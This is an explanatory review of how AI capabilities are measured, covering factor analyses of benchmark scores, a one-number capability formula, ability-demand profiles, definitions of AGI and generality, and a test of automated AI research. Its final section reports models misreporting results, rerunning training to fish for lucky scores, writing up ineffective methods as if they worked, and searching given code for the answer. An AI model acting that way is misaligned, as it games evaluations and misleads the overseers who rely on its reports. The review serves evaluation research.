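The correlation between two tests is then the share of their skills that they have in common. Rhymes and games share four out of five, which gives 0.8. Puzzles share three out of five with each of the others, which gives 0.6. These are the correlations from the first table, so the same calculation would give a factor that accounts for 80% of the variation in rhyme scores. But no single ability corresponds to that factor. Only skills 1 and 2 contribute to all three tests, and they are unrelated to each other and together account for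 40% of the variation in rhyme scores.

Unlike human test-takers, AI models also have a size that their developers choose, usually counted in parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two earlier studies that looked for factors in models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, and the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Model size explained about 25% of the differences between models on that factor.

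Shared training data can have a similar effect. Training on more of the web probably exposes a model to more poetry, game theory and test questions. Many public models are also modified copies of other models, so one good original can add dozens of models with high scores on every test to a dataset. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them, partly to avoid this kind of repetition.

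Scores in programming and mathematics can also rise together because companies work on both at the same time, whether or not models use the same ability for both. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in these two fields, where companies had deliberately tried to improve their models and where a computer can easily check answers. A fourth measure, which gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

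These causes don't rule out a general ability. Larger models might do better at everything because their size lets them develop a general capacity for reasoning. Test scores alone can't show whether this is the case. An experiment that disables one part of a model and checks which tasks suffer, as Lake and colleagues did with handwritten characters, is better suited to the question.

### One number for 179 models

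Ho and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and the score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The formula doesn't use a model's size or release date.

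The estimated capability is 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 2, the formula predicts a score of 79% for GPT-5 and 31% for GPT-4. Researchers can use these estimates to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because the 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

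The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The capability numbers also predicted how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below a set level, a measure that is not among the 38 benchmarks. Task length here is the time people need to do the task. The capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. If each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill, it would be unclear why a mixture of them predicts this length better than most do alone.

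However, part of the fit comes from the wide range of models. If researchers tested people aged three to thirty, scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball would all correlate strongly, because all three improve with age. AI models have likewise improved at most things since 2023. The best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, but the top ten in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other. The capability score therefore distinguishes old models from new ones better than it distinguishes current rivals.

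A single score also doesn't capture the different strengths of competing models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which a second dimension accounted for much of the remaining variation. Burnham named this dimension "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics.

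Epoch AI now publishes an index based on the same method. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on 166 points. The two models are therefore about equally capable on average, though one may not be able to replace the other in a particular job.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single dimension from the start and that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A strong common dimension across those benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence about tasks they hardly cover, such as writing an original metaphor.

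### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to separate the effect of size from the abilities themselves. The data came from a public leaderboard with scores for 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, covering things like sarcasm, logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects. The proposed model is

*B′ = L[w log n] + E*

Here *n* is each model's number of parameters and *w* is how strongly each ability rises with size. A model's abilities can still be higher or lower than its size predicts. *E* allows for error in each set of questions, such as odd wording. Apart from constants that set the scale for each set of questions, *B′* is

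*log((B − c) / (1 − B))*

where *B* is the raw score and *c* is the score expected from guessing. This conversion stretches the top of the scale, where small gains are hard to make. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves a model's errors.

In the ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work was mostly a stand-in for size.

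The results don't support that conclusion well. Kearns also fitted a version that used the converted scores but left out size. Its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the conversion broke up the dominant factor, not the information about size. In a separate check, Kearns used size to predict each score and then correlated what was left over. The average correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. However, parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, and the amount of training data might account for some of the remaining correlation.

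The three factors may also reflect difficulty more than separate abilities. The first involves simple tasks such as counting objects and improves in fairly small models. The second involves sarcasm and logical deduction and improves in larger models. The third involves tracking several changes in a row and appears mostly in the largest models. Tasks that models begin to solve at about the same size will correlate even if they require different skills.

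Adding size improved two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but it slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Kearns compared predictions only with those of methods from scaling research, which forecasts performance from size. In each trial, Kearns held out one set of questions, estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18 sets, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out set to predict the highest 20%.

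| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Main directions of variation, with no allowance for measurement error | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other scores predict far better than size alone, which is further evidence that the common dimension contains more than size. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637). Kearns's model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 sets, and one set, about the order of events in time, accounts for roughly 70% of its average advantage. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the study can't show whether the same factors would predict how well models write examples.

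### Rating what a question demands

Factors depend on which models and tests are in the table, and researchers have to guess afterwards what each factor means. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes a three-step method that starts from the test questions instead.

1. GPT-4o reads each question and rates how much it demands of each of a set of abilities and kinds of knowledge, following written descriptions of the levels.
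2. For each ability, the researchers plot how often a model succeeds as the demand rises. The model's level is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. A statistical program learns how a model's success depends on the ratings, and then predicts whether the model will get a new question right.

The method uses 19 dimensions, which draw on research into human and animal cognition as well as AI. They include attention, verbal comprehension, several kinds of knowledge, and monitoring one's own thinking. Some cover features unrelated to a question's subject that affect its difficulty, such as its length, how unusual it is, and how hard the answer is to guess. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, covered 15 models and 63 tasks. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially for new tasks.

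An example-generation test can use the same approach. Suppose one request is for a first-person haiku about friendship, and another is for a two-player game where Player 1 chooses action A with probability 0.3 in equilibrium. The ratings below are invented and range from 0 (none) to 5 (very high).

| Demand | Haiku | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 1 | 2 |
| Expressing ideas in words | 2 | 0 |
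| Reasoning with numbers | 1 | 4 |
| Specialist knowledge | 1 | 3 |
| Checking one's own work | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of guessing | 5 | 5 |

A model at level 3 on every ability would probably write a valid haiku but not a valid game. If it did well on questions that required as much knowledge of game theory but less arithmetic, its trouble with the game would more likely be with the arithmetic. Mancoridis and colleagues' scores couldn't distinguish weak arithmetic from weak knowledge of game theory. A profile also describes only one model, so it stays the same when testers add other models to the comparison, while the results of a factor analysis may change.

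But a profile of general abilities can't reveal a gap in a single concept. A request for a haiku about rain and a request for one about the sea would get the same ratings, so the method would predict equal success on both, even for a model that had learned that haiku are never about the sea. The method can help a tester judge whether a request is too hard for a model, but not whether the model has learned the right rule.

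Zhou and colleagues also rely on GPT-4o to rate the questions. They compared its ratings with people's and tried two other models as raters. But even accurate ratings describe how a question looks to a human reader. Counting syllables, for example, seems trivial to a person but may be hard for a model that processes words in pieces.

### Human abilities or a range of tasks?

Even a perfect profile does not settle how many abilities a system needs to count as generally intelligent. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like Freiesleben, they start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, including general knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-5 scored 57% overall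 and zero for storing new long-term memories.

An example-generation test covers little of this definition. A system could produce flawless examples of all 32 concepts in Mancoridis and colleagues' benchmark without sight, hearing or memory that lasts until the next day.

The best objection is that the ten abilities come from studies of how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit several abilities from the same theory to models' scores and could not get an acceptable result. The list still works as an inventory of what people can do, because that doesn't depend on how those abilities correlate in machines, but this doesn't justify weighting them equally. A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, yet it could never learn a job by doing it.

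Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from evaluation altogether. They point out that overlapping tasks can explain why scores correlate, as in Thomson's argument, so a hidden ability adds nothing that a tester needs. They also show that models' ranking on ARC-AGI puzzles differs from their ranking by users' preferences. Their alternative is generality, defined as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

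*generality = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q*

Here *f(t)* is the model's performance on task *t*, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. They compare three engineers who build robots to play sports. The first trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", which no single robot can have because the three games require incompatible things. The third aims for good average performance across all three games and succeeds, without assuming that athletic intelligence exists.

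The definition is practical because a tester can estimate the average from a sample of tasks. According to Dhar and colleagues, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred tasks drawn independently from *Q* would give about a tenth of the error of one.

Somebody has to choose *Q*, and the choice can change which model counts as more general. Suppose one model scores 90% on writing and 20% on planning, while another scores 60% on both. If the two kinds of task are equally likely, the second model is more general, averaging 60% against 55%. If writing makes up 80% of the tasks, the first model is more general, averaging 76% against 60%. A company can base *Q* on the work it needs done, but a *Q* for all intellectual tasks would face Raji and colleagues' objection to a benchmark of everything.

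Dhar and colleagues accept that an average alone isn't enough, because it can hide whether a model fails on easy tasks or hard ones. They add a measure that is higher when a model's successes fall within a narrow band of difficulty:

*Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh*

Here *ψ(h)* is the model's success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of its successes. *Γ* is lower for models with scattered results, but it is also lower for strong models. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond gets a *Γ* of about 3.5, while one that does the same up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. *Γ* is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

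### A test of original research

A model can have a high overall score and still do badly at something important. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. It was not in the training data of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to develop ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

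This is an example-generation test with an unusually demanding check. The model has to produce a new example of "a training method that works better", and the testers train with that method to see whether it does.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after the testers allowed for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have copied techniques it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups explained the methods in detail but left out that they had little effect or were not new, so someone who judged only the write-ups could have counted the methods as valid examples.

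Newer models did better, but they appeared to have prior information about the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, and it searched the code it was given for the method's initials. It didn't match the original result, although it tied for first on Epoch AI's general index that October and scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

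A low score on one hard task doesn't by itself mean that a model's abilities are uneven, because in Ho and colleagues' formula every model does badly when a task is difficult enough. The human result used for comparison was also a published success. Nobody gave ordinary researchers the same task and computing time, and most of them might have failed too. The stronger evidence of unevenness is that Astra seemed to know the answer but still couldn't make full use of it. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other inventions, which should help show whether models have trouble with research in general or with this one method.
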